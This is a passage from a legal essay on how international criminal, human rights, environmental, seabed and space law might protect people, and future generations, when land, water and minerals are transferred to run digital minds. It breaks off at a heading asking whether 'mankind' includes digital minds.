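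Marcus takes an example from the legal scholar Alexander Greenawalt that closely resembles the land transfer. Between 1962 and 1972, half of Paraguay's Aché people died during a campaign to free their land for economic development. If the government's goal was development, destroying the Aché was not genocide under the purpose test, even if the destruction was predictable. Greenawalt used the case to argue that knowledge of the result should be enough.

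### Whether foreseeing deaths is enough

The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000) sets a default standard of "intent and knowledge", based on Article 30 of the Rome Statute. Under that article, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC appeal judges interpreted the quoted phrase in 2014 as requiring virtual certainty. A minister who knows that closing dialysis clinics will kill patients therefore intends their deaths in the legal sense, even if the minister regrets them. If the minister thinks only that some patients might die, that is at most recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk), which does not meet the default standard.

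The definition of murder as a crime against humanity doesn't mention purpose, so virtual certainty that people will die should be enough to prove intent. Extermination is less clear because its definition uses the word "calculated", which can mean either "designed to" or "likely to". ABILA's proposed definition of starvation covers deprivation "calculated" to deny people sustenance, or deprivation that would be expected to cause acute malnutrition. The second category would add little if "calculated" already covered every foreseeable result.

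Scholars also disagree about what intent the war crime of starvation requires. In *Siege Starvation*, Dannenbaum illustrates the dispute with an army that surrounds a town and cuts off its food to make enemy soldiers surrender. On one view, the army commits the crime only if it means to use civilians' suffering as a weapon. On the other, it is enough that the army knows civilians will starve. Courts have done little to settle this, and the one decided case Dannenbaum cites as an exception comes from a Croatian district court in 1997.

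Those who prefer the narrow reading argue that sieges are militarily necessary and cannot work if food gets through. Some add that starvation is gradual, so there is time to prevent deaths. Dannenbaum replies that starvation is so wrong because it is slow. He compares it to torture, because hunger gradually turns people's bodily needs against their political commitments and even their love for their families. This argument supports the knowledge standard, since hunger affects its victims in this way whatever the army's purpose.

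Even the knowledge standard would not cover every wartime transfer. Suppose a government fighting a civil war diverts power from a rebel town's water pumps to data centres. If it does this partly to weaken the rebels, it may be using starvation as a method of warfare. If it would have done the same in peacetime to supply digital minds, the diversion is probably too loosely connected to the war for the crime to apply.

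The positions on each crime are as follows:

| Crime | War required? | Death required? | Is virtual certainty of the harm enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation as a method of warfare | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Extermination | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Murder as a crime against humanity | No | Yes | Probably |
| Genocide by conditions of life | No | No | No |

### Marcus's degrees of famine crime

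Marcus proposed a separate crime to deal with famines that governments cause without meaning to destroy a group. He divided official conduct into four degrees:

- **First degree:** officials deliberately use hunger to exterminate people.
- **Second degree:** officials recklessly continue a policy after learning that it is causing mass starvation.
- **Third degree:** officials are indifferent to a famine that they could arguably relieve.
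- **Fourth degree:** officials are too incompetent or corrupt to respond.

He would punish only the first two. His formal definition of the first-degree crime is broader than his description, because it covers anyone who "knowingly" creates, inflicts or prolongs conditions that starve a significant number of people. Officials who knew that the budget transfer would starve people would meet this definition even if they did not want to exterminate anyone. If they learned of the starvation only later and ignored the reports, they would commit the second-degree crime.

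Marcus accepted that existing law did not hold anyone directly responsible for committing these crimes recklessly. He relied instead on superior responsibility, which makes leaders liable when they recklessly fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. His example was the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, in which at least five million people starved while the Soviet government exported grain to pay for industrialisation. An official who took a family's last grain, knowing that they would starve, would commit the first-degree crime. A superior who had set the grain quota and then ignored reports of starvation would also be responsible.

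This argument requires that a subordinate committed a crime. In the budget transfer, a clerk might stop one food payment and an engineer might redirect one water main without either knowing the combined effect. The ministers who planned the transfer might be the only people who knew enough to be guilty, so prosecutors would have to prove the ministers' own knowledge.

### The budget transfer in peacetime

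Murder as a crime against humanity is the best fit for a budget transfer that kills people. Prosecutors would have to prove that the resulting cuts caused particular deaths and that officials were virtually certain people would die. A health ministry's forecast of thousands of deaths would be strong evidence, especially if ministers had read it before approving the budget.

Proving an attack "directed against" civilians would be harder. The defence would say that the policy was directed at helping digital minds and that the deaths were a side effect. Prosecutors could answer that the government deliberately took food and water from identifiable households, and that a good motive does not change what it did to them. Their case would be stronger if officials also blocked charities from replacing the lost food, since blocking them would not help the minds.

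Marcus recognised the difficulty and relied on decisions of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in which the scale of the acts could show a policy. Those decisions would help less at the ICC, because the Rome Statute expressly requires a policy to commit the attack. A court might well decide that adopting a callous budget is not an attack.

ABILA wants states to add starvation to a planned treaty on crimes against humanity, which they are due to negotiate in 2028 and 2029. Prosecutors could then rely on expected acute malnutrition without proving that anyone had died. ABILA points out that most people facing severe food shortages live outside war zones, so the war crime of starvation does not cover them. But its proposal still requires an attack on civilians, so it would solve the problem of intent but might not cover the budget transfer.

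### The land transfer in peacetime

The people in the land transfer may well be an ethnic group, which genocide law protects. Taking their land and leaving them with nothing to live on could count as imposing conditions of life that destroy the group. But the state wants the metals, not the group's destruction, so the Aché example suggests that a genocide charge would fail. Prosecutors would need evidence that the state also intended to destroy the group, such as officials pursuing the people after they had left or refusing them food elsewhere.

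A better charge would be forcible transfer of population, another crime against humanity. It means removing people by expulsion or other coercion from a place where they are lawfully present, without grounds that international law permits. Here the state does intend the harm, because it cannot clear the land without removing the people. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that a transfer can be forcible when intolerable living conditions leave people no choice but to go.

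Prosecutors would still have to prove a widespread or systematic attack. A planned clearance of a whole territory by police and bulldozers could qualify more easily than a budget cut, because officials would be acting directly against the people living there. If the company moved in without a licence, prosecutors would also have to show that it was an organisation with a policy of attacking civilians. They could charge its executives but not the company itself, because the ICC tries only human beings.

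## Duties owed to people in other countries, and the duties of companies

States owe most of the duties described so far to people in their own territory. But a company in one country may run digital minds using land, water and minerals that people in another country depend on to live. Those people's own government must protect them, but it may be too weak to do so, or it may have invited the company in. They would then need to rely on duties owed to them by the company's home state or the company itself.

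### Control of territory or persons

Article 2(1) of the ICCPR requires a state to ensure the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". In human rights law, jurisdiction means the kind of power over people that makes a state answerable for their rights. Courts usually find that a state has jurisdiction abroad when it controls territory, as an occupier does, or has physical power over a person, as when its soldiers hold a prisoner.

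The United States has long argued that the word "and" in Article 2(1) of the ICCPR limits its duties under the treaty to people who are both in its territory and under its jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice rejected that reading in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Court said the drafters only wanted to stop people living abroad from demanding that their state of origin secure rights that are the responsibility of their state of residence. The ICESCR has no clause on territory. The Court called its rights "essentially territorial", but accepted that the treaty could also apply to foreign territory where a state exercises jurisdiction.

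The Human Rights Committee uses a wider test for the right to life. Under paragraph 63 of General Comment 36, a state owes duties even to people outside any territory it controls if its activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The Committee applied a similar test in *A.S. v. Italy* (2020), after more than 200 people drowned in the Mediterranean. They had never been in Italian territory or custody, but they had called an Italian rescue centre, and an Italian naval ship nearby was slow to help. The Committee found that Italy had violated their right to life.

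### Control over the source of the harm

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in a 2017 advisory opinion. Colombia had requested the opinion out of concern about very large infrastructure projects in the Greater Caribbean (Siwior 2021, *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights Advisory Opinion OC-23/17*). The court held that a state can have jurisdiction over people abroad when an activity in its territory damages the environment and violates their rights, because the state has effective control over the activity and is in a position to prevent the harm.

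In 2019, 16 children and young people used this argument against Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey, whose emissions they blamed for harming them (Tigre and Lichet (2021), in *The CRC Decision in Sacchi v. Argentina*, describe the petitions). In its 2021 decision on Argentina, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the Inter-American test, which has four parts:

- The state effectively controls the source of the harm, for example because it can regulate it.
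- There is a causal link between what the state did or failed to do and the harm.
- The state could reasonably have foreseen the harm.
- The harm is significant, which means more than detectable but not necessarily serious.

The Committee found that Argentina had jurisdiction over all the children, wherever they lived. It still rejected the complaint because the children had not gone to the Argentine courts first, so it did not decide whether Argentina had violated their rights.

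In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), young people in Portugal made a similar argument to the European Court of Human Rights, claiming that the exceptional circumstances of climate change gave the 32 other states jurisdiction over them. The Court disagreed, reasoning that control over emissions is not control over the people they harm. It warned that accepting the argument would make states owe duties under the European Convention to people almost anywhere in the world. The Climate Litigation Database's *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Other States* records that the complaint against Portugal also failed, because the applicants had not used the Portuguese courts. Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) describes the ruling as consistent with the Court's earlier cases but points out that it leaves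 a gap in protection.

The Court's worry is a serious one for emissions, because every state produces them and they affect everyone. It is weaker when a few data centres drain a river that flows into a neighbouring country, since the victims are limited in number and the responsible state is easy to identify. The two tests would give these results:

| What happens | Control of territory or persons | Control over the source |
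|---|---|---|
| An occupier diverts local water to digital minds | Duty owed | Duty owed |
| Data centres drain a river upstream of another country | No duty | Duty probably owed |
| Companies buy so much farmland abroad that food prices rise there | No duty | Doubtful |

The wider test would be hard to use against the two countries where forecasters expect most digital minds to be produced. The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights or the Convention on the Rights of the Child. China has ratified the children's convention but has not accepted its complaints procedure.

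### Food, water and housing in other countries

The ICESCR does not specify where its obligations apply, and the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has interpreted them broadly. In General Comment 24 (2017), it concluded that a state must not interfere with Covenant rights abroad and must take reasonable steps to stop companies it can control from violating those rights. It also concluded that a state can be responsible for a violation it could reasonably have foreseen, even if other causes contributed.

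The Committee drew on the Maastricht Principles, which a group of legal experts adopted in 2011. The experts proposed that a state has duties wherever it exercises effective control, wherever its conduct foreseeably affects economic and social rights, and wherever it can exercise decisive influence. A government would breach both texts if it subsidised data centres knowing that they would deprive farmers across the border of irrigation water. But neither text binds states, and the experts did not represent governments.

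Several governments, including Canada, France and the United Kingdom, rejected part of this reasoning while negotiating the ICESCR complaints procedure. They described international assistance as a moral obligation, not a legal one. The resulting protocol allows complaints only from people "under the jurisdiction" of the state concerned.

These objections were mainly about whether rich countries must give aid. If the objectors are right, a rich state that has met its duties at home may give its surplus to digital minds instead of to hungry foreigners, but it does not follow that the state may take what those foreigners already have. A duty not to cause harm is much easier to defend than a duty to help everyone a state could help, because it is less demanding and has an obvious limit.

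### The climate opinion of July 2025

The International Court of Justice did not choose between these tests in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. The Court repeated that human rights treaties can apply when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad, but said it did not need to determine when a state does so, because the answer depends on each treaty.

Just Security's *Climate-Vulnerable States Vindicated in the Hague* (2025) reports that the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change was unanimous, as only four of its earlier advisory opinions had been. The Court reasoned that people cannot fully enjoy the rights to life, health, food, water and housing in a badly damaged environment. It concluded that a clean, healthy and sustainable environment is a precondition for many human rights, and that the right to one is "inherent in the enjoyment of other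 human rights". Commentators still disagree about whether this makes it a separate right that people can enforce. Helen Keller's chapter in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Jahn, Vinken and El Mahmoud, 2026) is titled "A Right to a Clean, Healthy and Sustainable Environment – or perhaps not (yet)?"

The Court observed that rising seas may displace populations and affect states' territory and their permanent sovereignty over natural resources, and concluded that this is "not without consequences" for self-determination. It did not say that a state violates another people's self-determination by emitting greenhouse gases.

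The most useful part of the opinion for people abroad is the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, because it does not depend on human rights jurisdiction. The duty binds every state. Foster (2025) notes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that the United States will remain bound after it leaves the Paris Agreement. The standard is due diligence, which means a state is responsible if it failed to take all the measures in its power to prevent significant harm, not merely because harm occurred.

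States owe this duty to all other states, because all have a common interest in shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Even a state that has suffered no damage can demand that another state stop violating the duty and compensate the victims, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

### From emissions to other resources

The opinion directly covers pollution from data centres. A state that let them run on coal power without adequately limiting the emissions could breach the duty, whether or not the computers ran digital minds. The Court also said that granting fossil fuel licences and subsidies may be unlawful.

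Some of the opinion's reasoning would also help people who lose other resources. Foster describes states' duty to regulate private actors as the "golden thread" of the opinion. A state that fails to regulate a company is responsible for its own failure, so the victims do not have to prove that the company acted on the state's behalf. A state also cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that others contributed. If data centres in three countries drained the same river, a country downstream could bring a claim against any one of the three countries.

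But the customary duty concerns environmental harm, and a company can impoverish people without causing any. Unlike draining a river, buying a country's farmland at the market price does not damage the environment, even if the country's residents can no longer afford food.

Proving causation would also be harder. To get compensation, a victim must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful act and the damage. The Court relied on climate science to connect emissions with heatwaves, floods and droughts. An economist could estimate how much data centres had raised the price of electricity, but fuel costs, weather and other buyers also affect the price.

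Other states would often have less standing to object, because one country's farmland, unlike the atmosphere, is not a shared part of the environment. They could object if the loss of farmland violated a people's right to self-determination, because the duty to respect that right is also owed to all states.

### What companies must do

Companies have some rights under human rights treaties but almost no duties. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main attempt to fill this gap without a treaty. Under them, companies should avoid infringing human rights and carry out due diligence. This means identifying the harm they might cause, acting to prevent it, checking the results and reporting on them. A company that planned the land transfer could not honestly complete this process and then go ahead. But the Principles are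 not binding, and companies face no penalty under international law for ignoring them.

The Guiding Principles also demand less of home states than General Comment 24 does. Their commentary says that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, though they may. The Committee took the opposite position six years later. Few states had changed the law in the meantime, so the Committee's position is better understood as an interpretation that many governments have not yet accepted.

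Limited authority supports the view that international law binds companies directly. In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), an investment tribunal considered Argentina's claim that a water company had violated residents' right to water. It held that the company had no duty under international law to supply them, but suggested that private parties may have a duty not to violate human rights. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers to sue a mining company, Nevsun, over alleged forced labour, reasoning that customary international law might apply to companies. The parties settled before trial. Both decisions would be more useful against a company that seized land than against one that bought it.

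States have been negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights since 2014. The Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to begin the talks, and the United States and the European Union members on the Council voted against. The eleventh round, in October 2025, ended without an agreed text. The drafts would require states to regulate companies and to give victims access to courts, so a finished treaty would do little about companies based in countries that refused to join.

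National and European laws already go further in some respects. France has required its largest companies to plan for and prevent serious human rights violations since 2017, and Germany passed a similar law in 2021. The European Union's 2024 due-diligence directive covers some foreign companies with large sales in Europe, which could include American AI companies. Its list of protected rights includes the right not to be deprived of means of subsistence, citing common Article 1 of the Covenants, so the directive makes part of the subsistence clause a duty on companies.

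In December 2025, however, EU negotiators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with the same turnover within the EU. They also postponed its application to 2029 and removed the common European rule on civil liability. To protect subsistence, the directive prohibits "unlawfully" evicting people or taking their land, forests and waters, so an ordinary purchase would probably not violate it.

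### When digital minds buy what people need

Suppose digital minds earn money, or companies earn it for them, and use it to buy farmland, water and electricity from willing sellers. Prices rise faster than wages until many people can no longer afford enough to live on, although nobody has stolen anything or broken a contract.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people have starved in much this way. In his account of the 1943 Bengal famine, the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, but wartime spending pushed food prices far beyond what rural labourers could afford. Other scholars dispute his supply figures, but they don't affect his general point that people who cannot pay for food can starve near full warehouses without anyone breaking the law.

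The sellers and buyers would probably not violate any human rights treaty. If a country recognised digital minds as legal persons, it could impose duties on them under its own law, but they would not become parties to the Covenants.

The main duty would fall on the state where the hungry people live, if it is a party to the ICESCR. In General Comment 12 (1999), the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said that a state must provide food directly when people cannot obtain it for reasons beyond their control. This duty applies whether the cause is a drought, a government policy or a richer buyer.

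Giving people money might not be enough. Suppose a region can produce 100 units of electricity a day. Households need 60 and can pay $2 a unit, but data centres will pay $5 a unit for all 100. The state would have to spend $180 a day to let households match that offer. If the data centres then offered $10, the state would have to spend $480 a day. Reserving 60 units for households would work better, because the data centres could not outbid them for that share.

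The owners might call this a taking of their property and demand compensation, especially if an investment treaty protected them. Tribunals have accepted that a state need not compensate investors for every reasonable regulation in the public interest, as in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), a dispute over tobacco packaging. A rule that reserved essential supplies for households would therefore be easier to defend than seizing a data centre. The state could also tax the buyers, but a poor state might have little to tax if the buyers and their wealth were abroad.

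The subsistence clause might also apply, because it does not specify who must do the depriving. A government could reply that the landowners chose to sell, but tenants and people who buy their food did not agree to those sales and could lose their livelihoods because of them. If enough people were affected, they could argue that by letting the sales continue, their state had failed in its duty to promote self-determination. No court has decided whether a series of voluntary sales can deprive a people of its means of subsistence.

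The buyers' home state would have the least certain duty. Under General Comment 24, it might have to act if it could foresee that its companies' purchases would leave people abroad without food. The state would argue that it controls neither foreign markets nor the people who depend on them, and that no single purchase caused the shortage.

Residents of the United States would have less protection against their own government, because it is not a party to the ICESCR. Under the ICCPR, they could argue only that the government must act once prices foreseeably threatened their lives.

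## Resources held for all humanity and for future generations

The rules described so far protect people who depend on land, water or income that someone else wants. Nobody lives on the deep seabed, the Moon or an asteroid, yet these places contain most of the resources that digital minds could use. In the transfer of unowned resources, a company mines these places for digital minds, and no living person loses food or a home. Anyone who wanted to stop the mining would have to rely on treaties that reserve these places for "mankind", or on the claims of people not yet born.

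### The common heritage of mankind

On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke to a General Assembly committee about polymetallic nodules, lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor. Using a mining engineer's estimates, he said the Pacific nodules held enough copper to last 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. He feared that the few countries with the right technology would divide the seabed among themselves, and he proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind.

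The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. States made the principle binding in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area":

- Under Article 136, the Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind.
- Under Article 137, no state, company or person may appropriate any part of the Area. All rights in its resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf.
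- Under Article 140, mining must be "for the benefit of mankind as a whole", with particular consideration for developing countries. The Authority must share the financial benefits equitably.

The parties also agreed in Article 311 never to amend the basic principle of common heritage. If "mankind" means humans, the parties could not lawfully amend the Convention to reserve the seabed for digital minds.

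Industrialised countries disliked the original mining rules, which limited production and could force companies to share their technology. A 1994 agreement removed both requirements and gave the largest economies more control over the Authority's decisions. It also delayed the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, and required it to begin through joint ventures. The three articles on common heritage stayed the same, but poorer countries lost much of the system meant to bring them income under that principle.

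### The unfinished mining rules

The Authority has been drafting rules for commercial mining since 2014, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. It has issued 31 exploration contracts, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports, but nobody has yet mined the Area commercially.

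The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, hoped to finish the rules by the end of 2026. A campaigner quoted in Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* counted more than 30 disagreements in the draft that March. The July session ended without a deal, and blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that more than 45 countries now support a moratorium until scientists understand the environmental effects.

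Benefit-sharing is the most important gap for digital minds. *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (Koch, 2026) lists it as unresolved, along with liability and environmental compensation. Article 140 entitles mankind to a share of the benefits but does not set its size. Until the Authority's members agree on the size, nobody can calculate how much of a mine's output a company could keep for digital minds.

### American licences outside the Authority

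The United States is not among the Authority's 172 members. It signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for mining in international waters. The agencies are using a 1980 law that Congress meant as an interim measure while states negotiated the Convention, as Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains.

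In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day through its American subsidiary. It wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich region between Hawaii and Mexico. Two of its other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, are exploring part of this area under contracts with the Authority.

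NOAA had not issued a mining permit by mid-November 2026. According to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), NOAA will decide by mid-December only whether to certify the application, meaning that the company has the means to carry out its plan and the plan meets the statutory requirements. An environmental review comes after that. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) instead describes the December decision as one on the permit itself. The company expects the permit before it commissions its collection system at sea, which is planned for the last quarter of 2027. In May, NOAA certified a separate application, for exploration only. Conservation groups sued over that certification in September because the agency had not published the supporting documents, according to Center for Biological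 Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

### Whether the seabed rules bind the United States

The United States holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). Carvalho disagrees, saying in AFP's *Deep-sea mining Push ‘unlawful’* (2026) that no country or investor alone has the right to tap resources outside its jurisdiction. RAND's *New Turmoil in Regulating Deep Seabed Mining on the High Seas* (2025) calls the point "a matter of considerable debate".

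The United States is not a party to the Convention, so the debate is about customary international law. Nearly every other state has accepted the common heritage principle, and the United States voted for it in 1970. But Congress stated in the 1980 law that the United States had cast that vote on the understanding that a later treaty would define the principle, and President Ronald Reagan rejected the Convention's mining rules when they appeared. In 1983 he called seabed mining a lawful freedom open to all nations. The United States could therefore claim to be a persistent objector, and the customary rule might not bind it.

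But the United States has not objected consistently to the Authority's monopoly on licences. It signed the 1994 agreement and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998, and several administrations asked the Senate to approve the Convention. The claim would be even weaker as a defence of owning the seabed, because the United States has not objected on that point at all. Its 1980 law expressly disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed or ownership of it.

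The company's foreign partners have a weaker legal case, because Article 137 forbids parties to the Convention to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules. Japan, where The Metals Company may process its first nodules, is a party, and so is Canada, where the parent company is based. In *Mining without rules*, Braw (2026) questions whether insurers and companies outside the United States would take part.

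No international court is likely to settle the dispute soon. Abdul Malik's *Navigating The Legal Depths Of Deep-Sea Mining* (2026) explains that the Convention's Seabed Disputes Chamber hears cases involving member states, the Authority and its contractors. It therefore cannot try the United States. In the Chamber's first contested cases, the two subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga challenged an inquiry into whether they had broken their contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to give the companies the information they had requested. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the proceedings as the first judicial examination of the limits of the Authority's discretion.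 The orders are provisional and do not clear the companies, but they mean that the Authority must follow a fair procedure before punishing a contractor for using the American route.

The Authority's members could also ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining by non-parties. Global Times' *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, predicted that they would consider this in July. The environmental group WWF said afterwards that their only significant decision, apart from the budget, was to give mining companies provisional observer status. They therefore probably did not request an opinion.

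### The province of all mankind

Space law has no equivalent of the Seabed Authority. The main text is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which has more than 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Article I requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", and calls this activity "the province of all mankind". Article II forbids national appropriation of space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means.

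A state therefore cannot own the Moon, but the treaty does not mention ownership of what someone digs out of it. Lawyers who favour mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the ocean. State practice gives them some support. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept the lunar rock they brought home, and in 1993 an auction house in New York sold a few Soviet grains and no government protested.

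The comparison with fishing is weaker for large-scale mining. Fish reproduce, and a boat that takes its catch leaves the sea for others to use. If a company broke up an entire asteroid to build computers, no asteroid would be left for anyone else. It is difficult to see how that differs from appropriating the asteroid, except that nobody would have formally claimed it. The treaty's drafters did not settle whether this counts as appropriation, and no court has ruled on the question.

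A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. In 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the non-binding Artemis Accords, affirming that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". More than 55 states had joined by the end of 2025. These laws and signatures are significant evidence of how states understand Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, but neither China nor Russia has signed the Accords.

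States have tried once to apply common heritage to space. Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and requires the parties to set up an international regime to govern mining when mining is about to become feasible. The agreement also covers asteroids and the other planets. But Saudi Arabia withdrew in early 2024, leaving 17 parties, none of them a leading space power.

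The UN committee on outer space has had a working group on space resources since 2021. The group's chair and vice-chair circulated draft principles in 2025, and the group is due to finish in 2027. Its mandate is to produce "initial recommended principles", so even if it succeeds, the result would not be a treaty.

### How much weaker "province" is

"Common heritage" applies to the seabed's resources, so a miner there takes something to which mankind already holds the rights. "Province of all mankind" applies instead to the activity of exploring and using space. It guarantees that every country may take part, but it does not make anyone the owner of the resources found there.

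| | Deep seabed | Outer space |
|---|---|---|
| What belongs to mankind | The Area and its resources | The activity of exploring and using space |
| Who licenses a mine | The Seabed Authority, for parties to the Convention | The company's own state |
| Must the miner share its profits? | Yes, at a rate still under negotiation | No specific duty, except possibly under the Moon Agreement |
| Who can hear a complaint | The Seabed Disputes Chamber | No specialised court |

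Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires space activities to benefit all countries. A developing country could argue that this includes a share of the profits, but practice is against it. Companies have earned money from satellites for decades without paying other countries a share, and in 1996 the General Assembly declared that states are free to decide how they cooperate in space. The weakest rules therefore apply to space, which has the most resources.

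### What the living owe to future people

Even if no state has a claim to an asteroid, people born centuries from now might want the metal. The American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss gave the best-known legal account of such claims in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). She argued that each generation holds the planet in trust for later ones and must respect three principles:

- **Conservation of options:** it must preserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that later generations can solve their problems and pursue their own values.
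- **Conservation of quality:** it must pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it.
- **Conservation of access:** it must give its own members fair access to what it inherited and preserve that access for later generations.

These principles do not require leaving every mineral in the ground. A generation that used up some copper but left cheap substitutes and better recycling might comply with all three. Nodules are a harder case because they take millions of years to form, and mining them could destroy habitats that no technology can replace.

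In *Minors Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of children sued to make the Philippine government cancel the country's logging licences. The Supreme Court let them sue for themselves and for generations yet unborn, relying on fairness between generations and a constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology. The ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not cancel any licence. In a 2014 case about an American warship that had damaged a reef, Justice Marvic Leonen warned that lawsuits on behalf of unborn people could bind them to the result of arguments they had no chance to make.

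Germany's Federal Constitutional Court avoided this difficulty in its climate order of March 2021 by relying on the rights of people already alive. A German statute required the country to cut emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but left the later cuts largely open. The reasoning had four steps:

1. Germany can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide if it is to keep its climate commitments. The government's expert council put the remaining budget at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020.
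2. The emissions that the statute allowed would use up most of this budget by 2030.
3. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so sudden cuts after 2030 would restrict nearly every kind of freedom.
4. The statute therefore already threatened the future freedom of the young complainants, and the legislature had to spread the burden more fairly over time.

The judges also held that the constitution obliges the state to protect the foundations of life for future generations, but that people not yet born cannot enforce this duty as a right. Parliament responded by raising the 2030 target to 65% and setting 2045 as the deadline for net zero.

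The German reasoning could apply to a transfer of resources. If a government let digital minds use most of a scarce supply within ten years, it could force severe rationing on people who are now children. The argument is strongest for resources that people cannot replace, such as groundwater that takes centuries to refill. It is less convincing for asteroid metal, because nobody's freedoms now depend on it.

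### Declarations and the climate opinion

Legal experts went further than most courts in the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations (2023), a separate text from the 2011 principles on duties abroad. They concluded that future generations hold human rights because human rights treaties set no time limit on who holds them. Governments were more cautious in the UN's Declaration on Future Generations (September 2024). They committed to safeguarding the "needs and interests" of future generations but did not declare that those generations have rights. Neither text is binding.

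The International Court of Justice took a similar middle course in its 2025 climate opinion (paragraphs 155 to 157). It described present generations as "trustees of humanity" who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on, and it called the relevance of fairness between generations "undisputable". But the Court treated this principle as a guide for interpreting other rules, and the principle cannot displace or go beyond those rules.

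Winzer and Adolph (2025), in *What the ICJ’s historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice*, regret that the Court avoided treating future generations as rights-holders, although the General Assembly's question had mentioned them. The principle can still affect decisions, because states must consider long-term consequences when they carry out their existing duties. Foster notes that the duty to prevent environmental harm covers risks that present activities create for the distant future. A state that licensed a seabed mine would have to consider what the sea floor would be like in a hundred years, but the principle could not forbid the mine if no other rule restricted it.

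### Whether people who do not exist can have rights

The courts' caution reflects a philosophical objection. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek argued in *Justice, Posterity, and the Environment* (2001) that someone who does not exist cannot have anything, including a right. Derek Parfit had also argued, in 1984, that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two they change who exists. If a country used up its minerals, the people born later could hardly complain that it had made them worse off, because under another policy they would never have been born.

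One reply is that an act can violate a right that doesn't exist until later. If someone buries a bomb that will explode in 150 years, the victims will have a right to life when it explodes. This answers Beckerman and Pasek quite well, but does not fully answer Parfit when the harmful policy is also the reason the victims exist. Brown Weiss answers that the rights belong to each generation as a group, whoever turns out to be in it. Lawyers are used to groups that outlast their members, since a people remains the same people after all its current members have died.

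Another approach, which the German court took, is to recognize a duty concerning future generations without granting them rights. A trustee can owe duties concerning a fund for grandchildren who may never be born. This is the easiest position to defend, but it doesn't settle who can go to court when the trustee is the government.

Digital minds make the objection harder to answer. A company could decide how many digital minds to run next year and what they will want, whereas nobody controls how many humans will be alive in 2200. If future beings had claims in proportion to their numbers, the company could increase its digital minds' share of the world's resources by announcing plans to create a trillion of them. This would not happen if the duty were owed only to those who will exist in any case, or under Brown Weiss's scheme, in which each generation has an equal claim regardless of its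 size.

### Whether "mankind" includes digital minds

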